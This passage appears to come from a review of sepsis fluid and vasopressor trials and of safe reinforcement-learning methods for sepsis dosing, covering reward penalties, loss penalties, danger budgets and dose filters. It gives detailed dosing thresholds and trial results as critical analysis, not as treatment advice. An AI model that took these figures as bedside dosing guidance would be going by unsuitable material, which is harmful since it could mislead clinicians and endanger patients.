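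In CLOVERS, Shapiro and colleagues enrolled patients whose blood pressure was still low after 1 to 3 litres of fluid. Patients entered the trial earlier, mostly in emergency departments. For the next 24 hours, one group received vasopressors first and fluid only as a rescue. The other was to receive 2 litres of fluid at once and more as needed, with vasopressors as a rescue.

| | CLASSIC | CLOVERS |
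|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,554, in Europe | 1,563, in the United States |
| Median fluid before the trial | about 3 L | about 2 L |
| Median fluid during the trial, restrictive vs comparison group | 1.8 L vs 3.8 L in intensive care | 1.3 L vs 3.4 L in 24 hours |
| Deaths, restrictive vs comparison group | 42.3% vs 42.1% by day 90 | 14.0% vs 14.9% before discharge home, by day 90 |
| Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 0.1 (−4.7 to 4.9) | −0.9 (−4.4 to 2.6) |
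| Serious adverse events, restrictive vs comparison group | 29.4% vs 30.8% of patients | 21 vs 19 events |

Given the confidence intervals, it remains plausible that restricting fluids saves about four or five lives per hundred patients, or that it causes about as many extra deaths in CLASSIC and nearly three per hundred in CLOVERS. The CLOVERS safety board stopped the trial early because a benefit had become unlikely. The liberal group had three reports of serious fluid overload and three of fluid in the lungs, while the restrictive group had none of either. These counts are very small, and staff knew which treatment each patient was receiving, which may have affected what they reported.

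Pooled trial results also show no clear effect of fluid restriction on mortality. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* combined four trials with 3,320 patients and found a relative risk of death of 1.00 with restriction (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10). *Lower vs Higher Fluid Volumes in Adult Patients With Sepsis*, an earlier meta-analysis, also found little or no difference but reported that the estimate was too imprecise to exclude benefit or harm. The 2026 guideline therefore accepts either restrictive or liberal fluids for patients who still have poor circulation after the first 30 mL/kg.

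The AI Clinician's policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The CLOVERS trial tested a shift in the same direction and found no clear gain in survival. This is a reason to doubt that such a shift would by itself save many lives, although the comparison is loose because the policy varies its doses by patient and most CLOVERS patients were only moderately ill.

Some patients may benefit from fluid restriction even though the average patient does not. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* analyzed the 196 CLOVERS patients with this condition. In the restrictive group 21.7% died, compared with 39.4% in the liberal group. A benefit is plausible because these patients can't easily get rid of extra fluid. But the researchers chose the subgroup after the trial, when chance differences are easy to find. An observational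 study cited in the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* also suggests the opposite for early treatment, since patients who did not get 30 mL/kg of fluid within three hours died more often, including those with end-stage kidney disease or heart failure.

### Why the fluid trials don't test the overload rule

Neither trial tested what happens when a patient with 10 litres of excess fluid gets more. CLOVERS excluded patients with fluid overload, and its liberal protocol required staff to stop fluids if signs of overload appeared. The restrictive groups were also protected from getting too little, since both trials allowed them fluid when the circulation was failing badly.

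CLASSIC lasted longer, but The Bottom Line reports that its groups had received 8.8 and 10.8 litres by day five, with fluid balances only about 800 mL apart. These totals don't subtract urine and other losses, so the typical patient in either group must have been well short of a 10-litre balance. *Fluids in sepsis*, a 2026 review, suggests that the 3 litres patients received before joining CLASSIC may have hidden a benefit of restriction.

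A trial of this kind could easily miss a large benefit from the rule. Suppose scenario D applies to 2 in every 100 patients, and following the rule cuts their risk of death from 60% to 50%. The death rate in the whole trial would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. At CLASSIC's death rate, researchers would need about 1.9 million patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Enrolling only patients to whom the rule applied would reduce the number needed to about 770.

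Such a trial could assign patients with fluid overload and adequate blood pressure either to a cap on fluid or to their doctor's usual choice. It would need more than 770 patients in practice, because doctors usually stay within the cap already.

Trials in African hospitals came closer to testing excessive fluid doses. In one trial of adults with sepsis in Zambia, a treatment protocol gave a median of 3.5 litres in six hours, compared with 2 litres under usual care. Shapiro and colleagues report that patients given less fluid had better outcomes in trials of this kind. These findings support the idea that too much fluid kills, but hospitals with few ventilators are less able to rescue a patient overloaded with fluid, so the harm may be smaller in Boston hospitals.

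Scenario D only limits how fast overloaded patients receive more fluid. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's (SCCM) online list of the 2026 recommendations, goes further and suggests removing fluid from patients with septic shock after the acute phase of resuscitation, usually with diuretics, which increase urine output. But SCCM rates the certainty of the evidence for removal as very low, so the guideline's agreement with scenario D adds little evidence for the rule.

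CVP is a weak criterion in both fluid scenarios. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* calls it a poor guide to whether a patient will benefit from more fluid and prefers dynamic tests, such as raising the patient's legs and measuring whether the heart then pumps more blood. In six trials, treatment guided by such tests reduced the need for dialysis and similar kidney support by about a quarter. Across 18 trials, most of them small, the effect on deaths was uncertain (relative risk 0.91, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.06). A rule based on a leg-raise test would have better support than one based on CVP, but a program can apply it only if staff perform the test and record the result.

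### Vasopressors and blood pressure targets

Most vasopressor trials have assigned patients to a blood pressure target and let doctors adjust the dose to reach it. SEPSISPAM compared mean arterial pressure targets of 65–70 and 80–85 mmHg in septic shock and found no difference in deaths, according to *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025). The higher target caused more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, but among patients with long-standing high blood pressure it reduced the share who needed kidney support by 10.5 percentage points. This benefit is a plausible reason for a doctor to keep such a patient's pressure above the usual target.

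The 65 Trial, published in 2020, tested a lower blood pressure target in patients aged 65 or over with low blood pressure caused by widened vessels, whether from sepsis or another cause. Intensive care units in England, Wales and Northern Ireland aimed for a MAP of 60–65 in one group and gave the other usual care. The groups actually averaged 67 and 73. Among 2,463 patients, 41.0% died within 90 days in the lower-target group and 43.8% under usual care. *A Machine-Learning Approach for Estimating Subgroup- and Individual-Level Treatment Effects* gives the difference as 2.85 percentage points fewer deaths with the lower target, with a confidence interval from 6.75 fewer to 1.05 more. UMEM's *Educational Pearls*, a teaching site for emergency doctors, reports no significant difference in serious adverse events, including kidney failure and heart injury. Less vasopressor was therefore probably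 safe for these patients and may have helped them.

*Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger evidence of harm from the OPTPRESS trial in Japan. The trial assigned 518 patients aged 65 or over with septic shock to a mean arterial pressure (MAP) target of either 80–85 or 65–70 mmHg. Within 90 days, 39.3% of the high-target group had died, compared with 28.6% of the low-target group, a difference of 10.7 percentage points (confidence interval 2.6 to 18.9). Patients with long-standing high blood pressure did not benefit from the higher target.

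The true effect may be smaller, because the trial stopped early after an interim analysis suggested harm, and trials stopped this way tend to overestimate the effect. The high-target group also had slightly more illness at the start, although adjusting for this gave similar results. It is also unclear how the high target might have caused harm. Disturbed heart rhythms, loss of blood supply and serious bleeding were somewhat more common with the high target, but none of these differences was statistically significant, and doctors attributed most of the extra deaths to sepsis itself.

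Vasopressor doses in OPTPRESS were far below scenario B's limit of 0.65 µg/kg/min. Patients in the high-target group received a median of 15.6 mg of norepinephrine over three days. For a 55 kg patient on the drug for 65 hours, that averages about 0.07 µg/kg/min, roughly a ninth of the limit, though many also received vasopressin, a second vasopressor. If doses this low can harm older patients by keeping MAP in the low 80s, a dose nine times higher at a MAP of 95 is very likely to harm them too. This is an extrapolation, but it is based on a randomised result and is in the direction expected from physiology.

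The same trial shows a large gap in the rules. A policy could use moderate vasopressor doses to hold an 80-year-old's MAP at 85 for three days without violating scenario B, even though OPTPRESS found about ten more deaths per hundred patients under that treatment. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* recommends an initial MAP target of 65 for adults with septic shock and suggests 60–65 for those aged 65 or over. A rule that discouraged vasopressors when MAP is well above these targets, with exceptions for conditions such as brain injury, would have better trial support than scenario B and apply to many more decisions.

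### Untreated low pressure and sudden changes in dose

The pressure trials don't test scenario A, in which severe low pressure goes untreated, because their lowest target was 60–65 and patients in that group averaged 67. The case for treating it is mainly physiological. The brain and kidneys can keep their blood flow steady until MAP falls to about 60, but below that, flow drops with pressure. Observational studies also link persistent low pressure to worse outcomes.

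There is no trial here because few doctors would agree to leave patients in shock untreated for an experiment, not because they doubt that severely low blood pressure is dangerous. The guideline classes immediate treatment as a good practice statement, a category for advice whose benefit is unequivocal but hard to test. There is more doubt about the exact cut-off and about patients who seem well at a MAP of 54, the group in which doctors most often broke the rule.

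How early to start vasopressors is a separate question. *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* describes a small blinded trial, CENSER, in which patients who received low-dose norepinephrine early had fewer abnormal heart rhythms and less fluid in the lungs. CLOVERS, a much larger trial, found no clear difference in deaths between earlier and later vasopressors, and neither result supports giving no treatment at all.

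Limits on sudden dose changes have weaker support. Norepinephrine acts quickly, so a large change in dose can cause a large swing in blood pressure, but this doesn't establish how large a change harms a patient. Trials of pressure targets don't establish this either, because they randomised the target pressure, not the size of each dose change. Wieruszewski and Jozwiak (2026), in *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock*, note that there are no formal recommendations on how quickly to reach the target. The guideline also allows doctors to start vasopressors and fluid together in unstable shock, when the patient may need a rapid dose increase. Jia and colleagues' limit on dose changes is therefore a reasonable precaution based on expert judgement.

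### How strong the support is for each rule

The ratings below apply to the danger each rule describes. Experts chose the exact cut-offs in the four scenarios, and no trial has tested them.

| Rule | Best available support | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A: severe low pressure left untreated | organ blood flow falls; records link lasting low pressure to worse outcomes | strong physiological, some observational |
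| B: high vasopressor dose at high pressure | more deaths with a high pressure target in older patients | randomised but indirect |
| C: no fluid despite low pressure and low CVP | fluid restores volume; records favour early fluid | physiological and observational, weakened by CVP |
| D: more fluid despite overload | swelling of lungs and kidneys; confounded links with death | physiological and observational |
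| Sudden change in vasopressor dose | the drug acts within minutes | physiological and expert opinion |
| Lactate above a limit | higher lactate predicts death | observational |
| Departure from a guideline | varies with the recommendation | from randomised to expert opinion |

One weakness of lactate limits is that lactate can predict death without causing it. A policy may lower lactate by treating the shock or by giving more fluid than the patient can tolerate. SCCM suggests using repeated lactate measurements to guide treatment but advises against waiting for lactate to become normal before stopping fluids. A policy trained to stay below a lactate limit could learn to keep giving fluid to lower lactate, unless a separate rule limits fluid.

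A safety rule taken from a guideline is only as reliable as the recommendation behind it. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* rates the evidence for a MAP target of 65 mm Hg over higher targets as moderate, but rates the evidence for the first 30 mL/kg of fluid as low because it comes from observational studies. Guidelines can also disagree. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* suggests at least 30 mL/kg, while the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine suggests up to 30 mL/kg, so a policy that gives 35 mL/kg follows the first recommendation but violates the second.

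## Penalising dangerous actions during training

A learning program follows a safety rule only if breaking it lowers the program's score. Sepsis researchers have penalised rule-breaking in two ways. Some subtract points from the reward whenever a recorded decision breaks the rule. Others add a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that a neural network is trained to reduce. Both methods discourage dangerous actions without forbidding them, and dangerous recommendations remained in both of the main sepsis experiments.

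### How a penalty reverses a choice

Suppose the MAP of the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia has fallen to 52. Leaving her untreated has a Q-value of 62, compared with 50 for giving her a low dose of vasopressor and a little fluid. Leaving her untreated breaks the rule in scenario A, but it can still look better in the records because doctors seem to have tolerated low pressure mainly in patients who were fairly well and likely to survive anyway.

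With a penalty of p points, the Q-learning target for a recorded step that breaks a rule becomes

r − p + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Once the values converge, leaving the patient untreated is worth 62 − p, where p is the penalty, and the low-dose treatment is still worth 50. The recommendation changes only when p exceeds 12, the gap between the two values without the penalty. A penalty of 11 lowers the value of the dangerous choice to 51, so the policy still recommends it.

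A larger penalty also lowers the value faster. With p = 30 the target is 32, and if each update moves the value a tenth of the way to the target, it drops below 50 on the fifth update. With p = 12.5 the target is 49.5, and it takes 31 updates to drop below 50. A dangerous dose that doctors never gave to such patients gets no penalty, because offline learning has no record of it to penalise.

The penalty takes fewer points from doses in earlier windows than from the penalised dose itself. The update for the previous window uses the value of the best action in the woman's current state. Once that action is the low-dose treatment, the state is worth 50 instead of 62, so the dose that led to it loses about 12 points, even if the penalty is 100.

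All of this assumes that the program can tell which patients have a MAP below 55. The AI Clinician can't do so reliably, because it sorts patients into groups and treats everyone in a group as being in the same state. Some of the patients in group c who received action a may have been in danger from it and others not. Learning then averages the penalty over all of them:

Q with penalty (c, a) ≈ Q(c, a) − p × h(c, a)

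Here h is the share of those recorded cases that broke a rule. If 30% of the untreated patients in the woman's group had a MAP below 55, a penalty of 30 takes only 9 points from the value of leaving the group untreated. The smallest penalty that reverses the choice is 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40.

| Penalty | Value of no treatment if every recorded case broke the rule | Value of no treatment if 30% of cases did | Value of low-dose treatment |
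|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 62 | 50 |
| 10 | 52 | 59 | 50 |
| 20 | 42 | 56 | 50 |
| 30 | 32 | 53 | 50 |
| 50 | 12 | 47 | 50 |

### The retrained AI Clinician

Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician in 2022 with a penalty added to its reward. They kept the reward for survival at 90 days and subtracted 30 points for each recorded decision that fell under one of their four hazardous scenarios. Doctors had made these decisions, and the program learned from them. The University of York's blog post instead describes the AI as losing points when it suggested a dangerous dose.

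They then compared three sets of decisions at the same 984,269 points in the training data: what doctors did, what the original AI Clinician would have recommended, and what the retrained version would have recommended.

| | Dangerous choices | Share of all decision points | Share of the roughly 158,000 at-risk points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.0% | 12.7% |
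| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.9% | 12.0% |

Festor and colleagues report a 12% reduction, from 21,489 to 18,929. By coincidence, the retrained policy also still chose a dangerous action at roughly 12% of at-risk points. Doctors did so at 13.6%, so the policy improved on them by less than two percentage points. A reader who sees only the 12% reduction could easily think the penalty had a larger effect than it did.

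More than half of that improvement came before the penalty was added. The original policy already made 1,410 fewer dangerous choices than doctors, and retraining removed another 1,150, or 5.7% of the original policy's total. The penalty may not account for all of the second reduction, because the team also switched the learning method from policy iteration to Q-learning. But they report that a penalty of 30 was necessary to alter the policy, which suggests that Q-learning with a smaller penalty left it mostly unchanged.

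The doctors' total may be wrong. Their dangerous choices in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported figure. Decisions counted under two scenarios could explain a difference, but scenarios A and C can share at most 356. The other 644 would have to involve patients with a MAP above 95 and severe fluid overload who were getting the top dose of both drugs. That would be more than a fifth of the cases in scenario B, which seems too many. If the true total is 22,489, the retrained policy's reduction is about 16%, though the number of dangerous choices it still made doesn't change.

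These counts also come from the program's training data. A test on patients it had never seen would be better evidence of how the policy behaves in general. And the counts don't include dangers that the policy's own earlier doses would have created, because the patients' conditions resulted from their doctors' treatment.

### What the total conceals about fluid overload

Doctors gave the dangerous dose of fluid in 37.4% of cases in scenario D, but the article's text does not give a comparable rate for either policy. A chart shows the rates for each scenario, and its caption says that the original policy did better than doctors and the retrained policy did better than the original. However, in a separate table, the improvement from retraining is significant in three scenarios but not in the fourth.

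The totals don't show how many of the retrained policy's 18,929 dangerous choices were overload doses. If the policy did no worse than doctors in any scenario, as the chart indicates, there could be very few, provided it handled the other three scenarios about as doctors did. There could also be nearly as many as doctors gave, if the improvement came from treating low pressure. These two policies would treat a patient whose lungs are filling with fluid very differently.

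Even if the retrained policy made as many dangerous choices as doctors did in scenarios B, C and D, those would account for only 6,859 of its total. That leaves at least 12,070 in scenario A, untreated severe low blood pressure, which had 29,089 at-risk points. The retrained policy therefore left severe low blood pressure untreated at least 41% of the time, compared with 53.7% for doctors. If this behaviour is obviously dangerous, it is hard to call the retrained policy safe.

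The original policy's better record on fluid overload is probably due in large part to its general tendency to give less fluid, a connection Festor and colleagues also make. This tendency is a disadvantage in scenario C, where the danger is giving no fluid, and there they found no significant difference between the original policy and doctors.

Their significance test also needs some care because it treats every decision as independent, although many decisions come from the same patient and both sides are judged on the same cases. A difference of less than one percentage point would be significant with the 29,089 cases in scenario A, but it would have to be about five points with the 661 cases in scenario C. The lack of a significant result in scenario C may therefore reflect the small number of cases more than the policy's behaviour.

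### Why dangerous choices remain

The AI Clinician's patient groups may be the cause. The safety rules depend on individual measurements, such as whether a patient's MAP is 54 or 56, but the policy gives the same dose to everyone in a group. Festor and colleagues mention no change to the groups in describing the retraining, so the new policy presumably had the same limitation.

But grouping alone can't force a policy to break these rules. A policy that gives every patient a little fluid and a low dose of vasopressor would make no dangerous choices in the four scenarios, even with every patient in a single group, because it never leaves low blood pressure without a vasopressor, never withholds fluid completely, and never gives the top dose of either drug. Any of the nine combinations of levels 1 to 3 for both drugs satisfies all four rules for every patient. The 18,929 remaining dangerous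 choices were therefore avoidable within the action grid.

Grouping can weaken the penalty, as in the second column of values in the worked example. Only 2.9% of decision points had a MAP below 55. Since the program groups patients by close to 50 measurements, many of these points were probably grouped with patients whose pressure was higher. If a tenth of the untreated patients in a group were in danger, the 30-point penalty would lower the value of leaving that group untreated by only 3 points.

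Confounding may add to the problem. If the untreated patients were healthier in ways that were not recorded, the gap in value could exceed 30 points in some groups, and the penalty would fail in those groups even if every case was dangerous.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by looking at the groups in which the retrained policy still makes dangerous choices. If few of the recorded cases there broke a rule, averaging has diluted the penalty, and the remedy is to describe patients in more detail. If nearly all of them broke one, the estimated benefit was larger than the penalty. A larger penalty would change the choice but would not correct the faulty estimate.

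Because nine dose combinations are always permitted, a policy can reach a perfect safety score by giving all patients low or moderate doses of both drugs, even those who need neither. Retraining moved the AI Clinician somewhat in this direction, as the new policy recommended low-dose vasopressors more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that this change was a response to untreated low blood pressure in scenarios A and C. That makes sense for scenario A, where any dose of vasopressor satisfies the rule even if it is too small to raise the pressure, but not for scenario C, where a policy can satisfy the rule only by giving fluid.

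If the policy treats a whole group because some of its members have low blood pressure, the others get a vasopressor they may not need. The OPTPRESS results make this unneeded treatment a concern for older patients, but none of the four rules would classify it as dangerous.

### A penalty on sudden dose changes

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) added a penalty to the loss for vasopressor jumps from no drug to the top level, or back, within one time window. They started from the deep Q-network of Raghu and colleagues, which takes each patient's own measurements and so avoids the problem of grouping patients. They changed the outcome from death in hospital to death within 90 days, because some dying patients choose to go home. They also removed the time already spent in treatment from the patient description, since doctors wouldn't stop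 treating someone just because treatment had gone on for a long time.

They trained this network on 20,938 patients from MIMIC-III and tested it on another 2,160. Under the policy, 756 of the test patients (35%) would have had the maximal jump at some point in their stay, compared with 57 (2.6%) under their doctors. The network's only input was the patient's present condition, and nothing in its reward penalised swings between doses.

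Jia and colleagues then made two changes. They added the latest change in vasopressor dose to the patient description, and they added a third term to the network's loss:

L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ × max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ × max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and E is an average over the training records. The first term is the usual squared error between the network's Q-value and its target. The second, which Raghu and colleagues had already used, discourages Q-values beyond ±20. V_change in the third term is the dose the network now ranks highest minus the dose in the previous window, in µg/kg/min. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two added terms count.

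For a jump from no dose to the top level, V_change is 0.786 and the third term is λ₂ × 0.036. The third term is zero for any smaller change on the grid. Unlike a reward penalty, this term doesn't change the target, so the penalty for a later jump doesn't lower the Q-values of earlier doses.

After both changes, 170 of the 2,160 patients (7.9%) would have had a maximal jump, a fall of 77.5%. A chart of each patient's largest dose change also shows smoother dosing overall, so the network doesn't seem to have merely replaced jumps of 0.786 with slightly smaller ones. The new policy gave vasopressors 24% of the time, compared with 38% before the changes and 15% for doctors. Its estimated value was lower than the original network's but higher than the doctors'.

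This effect is much larger than the one Festor and colleagues achieved, though the new policy still produced maximal jumps in 8% of patients, compared with 3% for doctors. In their 2021 paper on the same policy, Jia and colleagues concluded that it met their requirement to be "close to clinician practice". They had set no number for "close", and someone could reasonably conclude the opposite from these figures.

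It is also unclear what a "jump" under the policy would mean for a real patient. The test appears to compare each recommendation with the policy's previous recommendation, while the loss compares it with the dose the doctor recorded giving in the previous window. Suppose the policy recommends the top dose in every window and the doctor gives no drug. The recommendations never change, so the test would count no jumps, but a doctor who started following the policy partway through treatment would go from no drug to the top dose.

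### Whether the penalty caused the improvement

As written, the third term can't have affected what the network learned. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a very slight change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. But V_change depends on an argmax, which picks the action with the highest Q-value, and a very slight change in the weights almost never changes which action is picked.

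Suppose the patient is on no vasopressor, the top dose has a Q-value of 9.0, and a low dose has 8.8. The network recommends the top dose and incurs the penalty of λ₂ × 0.036. If the top dose's value falls to 8.9, the recommendation and the penalty stay the same. The penalty disappears only when the value falls below 8.8. Everywhere except at that threshold, the penalty's slope with respect to the value is zero, so the penalty does not lead gradient descent to lower the value. Increasing λ₂ does not help, because it only multiplies the zero slope.

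Something else must then explain the fall from 35% to 7.9%, unless the code Jia and colleagues ran differs from the formula. The code they released could contain a smoother version of the term. A common substitute for the argmax is an average of all the doses, weighted towards those with high Q-values. This average shifts slightly whenever the network's weights change. Neither paper describes this substitution.

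The new entry in the patient description is a more likely cause. A network given the latest change in dose can learn from the records that large changes rarely follow one another. But the 2020 paper describes the entry ambiguously, as the difference between the current dose and the previous one. If "current" means the dose that the doctor was about to give in that window, the entry reveals part of the doctor's decision, and the policy may look smoother because it is partly copying that decision. This problem doesn't arise if "current" means the last dose already given.

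Variation between training runs could also have contributed, since networks trained from different random starting points can reach different policies. The team also tuned the training settings by hand on a separate set of 2,149 patients. A term with no slope can still affect the result if researchers use the total loss, or the number of jumps, to choose which version of the network to keep. The drop in vasopressor use from 38% to 24% probably explains part of the change, because a policy that gives the drug less often has fewer opportunities to jump.

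Since Jia and colleagues made both changes together, their results can't separate these explanations. Separating them would require four networks: one with neither change, one with only the new entry, one with only the new loss term, and one with both. Training each several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Until someone does this, the experiment is good evidence that a differently trained network can make fewer jumps, but it only weakly supports using a loss penalty to reduce them.

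Loss penalties do work in other designs. Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment*, used a network that outputs a dose on a continuous scale instead of choosing among 25 fixed actions. A slight change in the network's weights produces a slight change in dose, so training can use the slope of a dose penalty to adjust the weights. Huang and colleagues added a penalty because learned policies tended to recommend minimal doses for the sickest patients, which is nearly the opposite of Jia's problem.

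### How large the penalty should be

On the AI Clinician's reward scale, which runs from −100 for death to +100 for survival, each percentage point in a patient's chance of survival is worth 2 points. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, a penalty of 30 makes avoiding one dangerous decision worth as much as raising the patient's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. Jia and colleagues used a scale from −15 for death to +15 for survival, on which the equivalent penalty would be 4.5. A reward penalty of 30 on that scale would be twice the penalty for death, and it would push Q-values far beyond the ±20 range that their loss term is meant to maintain.

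Festor and colleagues found the penalty of 30 by trial and error, not from any such comparison. It was the amount "necessary and sufficient to alter the AI policy". Trial and error is a reasonable way to find out whether a penalty can work, but it makes the size of the penalty depend on errors in the Q-values. If confounding makes untreated low blood pressure look 25 points better than it is, the first 25 points of the penalty only offset that error, and only the remainder reflects the danger. The right penalty could therefore differ for another hospital's records, or for the same records with the patients grouped differently.

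Festor and colleagues also used the same 30-point penalty for all four scenarios. This treats leaving a patient in severe shock as equal to giving more than 240 mL of fluid an hour to someone who is overloaded. Clinicians would probably rank these dangers differently, and the penalty needed to change a decision also depends on how well the patient groups separate the people at risk. Festor and colleagues say that developers could tune the penalty for each scenario to balance safety against performance. To do that well, developers would need to report the dangerous choices in each scenario at every penalty they tried, because a combined total would not show whether one danger had fallen while another rose.

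Too large a penalty can reverse the ranking of outcomes. For example, a patient's doctors might tolerate a MAP of 54 for seven time windows because she is otherwise well, and she survives. At 30 points per dangerous decision, she earns 100 points for surviving and loses 210 in penalties, which totals −110. A patient who dies without a single dangerous decision scores −100, so the program would learn that the death was the better result. A 30-point penalty causes this reversal after seven dangerous decisions in one stay, and a 100-point penalty after three.

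Raising the penalty would also push the policy further towards the combinations that never break a rule. With a large enough penalty, the policy would choose from those nine and a few others whenever any patient in a group might be at risk, and it would use the estimates of benefit only to choose within that set. The count of dangerous choices would fall to zero, but some patients would receive vasopressors only because someone else in their group had low blood pressure.

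A penalty has the advantage over a ban of allowing exceptions. A patient with a brain haemorrhage may need a high dose of vasopressor at a MAP of 100, and a penalised policy can still recommend it if the records show a large enough benefit. This works only if the diagnosis is among the program's inputs and its estimates are sound. A penalised policy can also recommend a dangerous dose whose apparent benefit comes from confounding or from a few patients who survived by chance, and the program cannot distinguish this from a real benefit.

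A reward penalty combines survival and safety in a single number, so nobody can tell from a Q-value how much danger the policy involves. Yan and Shen (2025) avoid this by measuring danger separately from reward and constraining it. Designers can then set the amount of danger to allow directly, instead of guessing what size of penalty will produce it.

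## Setting limits: cost budgets in training and filters at the moment of dosing

Designers who measure danger separately from the reward can cap the total danger while the policy is learning, and can also check each dose just before the patient would receive it. Because the cap applies to an average over all patients, a policy can meet it and still treat a few of them dangerously. The check applies to every patient, including those few.

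### A budget for danger

With a cost budget, the program receives two numbers after each time window: the usual reward r and a cost c, which is 1 if the dose broke a safety rule and 0 if it didn't. Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, write its goal as

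maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ κ

The sums run over every window of a stay, γ is the discount factor and κ is the budget. E is an average over the patients the policy would treat and the ways their illness might develop. If κ is 0.1 and discounting is negligible, the policy can give up to one forbidden dose for every ten patients.

Most learning algorithms can maximise only one number, so researchers often use the Lagrangian method, which combines the two totals:

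J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − κ)

J_r and J_c are the expected total reward and cost of policy π, and λ is a price for each forbidden dose. At any fixed λ, the policy faces the same choice as under a reward penalty of λ points. But here the designers choose the budget and the program finds the price, by repeating the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_c(π) − κ))

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls when there is room to spare.

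Suppose a policy treats 1,000 patients, and 300 of them each reach one point where a forbidden dose has a higher Q-value than the best permitted dose. The gap is 6 points for the 100 patients in group A, 12 for the 100 in group B and 40 for the 100 in group C. The budget is 0.1 forbidden doses per patient, and η is 25.

| Price λ | Groups that get the forbidden dose | Forbidden doses per patient | Change in λ |
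|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B and C | 0.3 | +5 |
| 5 | A, B and C | 0.3 | +5 |
| 10 | B and C | 0.2 | +2.5 |
| 12.5 | C | 0.1 | 0 |

At λ = 12.5, the policy meets its budget exactly and λ stops changing. Yet each of the 100 patients in group C still receives one forbidden dose, and no other patient receives any, so the average is 0.1 per patient.

Using the budget on group C is also worrying because the method keeps the forbidden dose where its estimated advantage is largest, and large advantages are often errors. An advantage of 40 points means a 20-percentage-point gain in survival from a single four-hour dose, which is more likely to come from chance or confounding than from the drug.

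A budget can even require an arbitrary choice between patients. If κ were 0.15, the policy could give the forbidden dose to all of group C and half of group B. Because the program cannot distinguish between the members of group B, the best policy under that budget would pick the 50 at random, which a doctor could hardly defend at the bedside.

An average also does not show how many patients are in danger. Among 1,000 patients, 100 forbidden doses could go to 100 patients once each or to 20 patients five times each, and the average cost would be the same. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* instead limits the probability that a patient leaves a safe region at any point during treatment, including between dosing decisions. A similar limit of 5% on the probability that a patient ever gets a forbidden dose would reject the policy that endangers 100 patients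 and accept the one that endangers 20, even though those 20 would get five forbidden doses each.

Setting κ to zero would in principle remove every forbidden dose, and in the example it would push λ above 40. But the program estimates J_c from the records of patients whom doctors treated, so a policy may meet a budget of zero according to that estimate and still exceed it in use.

A very small budget can also be impossible to meet if the cost depends on the patient's condition. Gross analyzed the ICU-Sepsis simulator with a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities over every path through a model. He found that under any policy, at least 52.7% of simulated patients pass through a state in the lowest quarter for blood pressure, and at least 44.3% pass through one in the highest quarter for organ failure. If a designer allowed only 40% of patients to enter a low-pressure state,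 λ would rise without limit and the policy would eventually ignore survival. Budgets on forbidden doses don't have this problem as long as every state has a permitted dose.

### Checking every dose

A filter, also called a shield, leaves the policy as it is and checks what it recommends. If A_safe(s) is the set of permitted doses for a patient in state s, the patient receives

- π(s), if π(s) is in A_safe(s)
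- a replacement from A_safe(s), if it isn't

A filter checks each dose rather than an average across patients. If it were applied to the 100 patients in group C, none of them would get the forbidden dose, however large its estimated advantage. The filter also doesn't depend on the Q-values being right, and hospital staff can read and test its rules without understanding the network. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* used a simple method of this kind to enforce hard limits on policies for sepsis and diabetes.

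The filter's designers still have to decide what the patient gets when the filter blocks a recommended dose. For example, the policy might recommend no vasopressor and the highest fluid level for the man with 11.5 litres of excess fluid and a MAP of 78, but the fluid-overload rule forbids giving him that much fluid.

| How the filter picks a replacement | What the man would get | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
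| Highest Q-value among permitted doses | possibly fluid level 3, 180–530 mL | uses the same estimates that favoured the forbidden dose |
| Permitted dose closest to the policy's choice | fluid level 3, 180–530 mL | stays as near the danger as the rule allows |
| Random permitted dose | any of the 20 permitted combinations | a one-in-five chance of the top vasopressor level |
| Fixed cautious dose | no fluid | may undertreat other patients |
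| No dose, and an alert to the doctor | whatever the doctor decides | adds work and gives no advice |

If the filter substituted the closest permitted dose, he would still receive 1.1 to 3.2 litres more fluid over the next day, all within the rule. For this patient, giving no fluid or alerting the doctor is better. But a filter that replaced every forbidden dose with "no treatment" would be disastrous in scenario A, where the danger is withholding treatment. The replacement therefore has to depend on which rule the policy broke.

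A filter can also add treatment because of a bad measurement. If a faulty pressure line reads 50 when the true MAP is 75, a policy that relies on several other measurements might still recommend no drug. The filter, following scenario A, would override that recommendation and give a vasopressor or fluid.

### When no permitted dose is good

Sometimes the rules forbid every available dose. If a patient is on the top vasopressor level, 0.786 µg/kg/min in Jia and colleagues' grid, and their MAP rises to 100, Scenario B forbids doses above 0.65, so the patient must come down at least one level. The next level is 0.27, a drop of 0.516. Jia and colleagues' limit of 0.75 on sudden changes allows this, but a stricter limit of 0.5 would leave the patient with no permitted level. A dose of 0.6 would satisfy both rules, but the grid has no such level.

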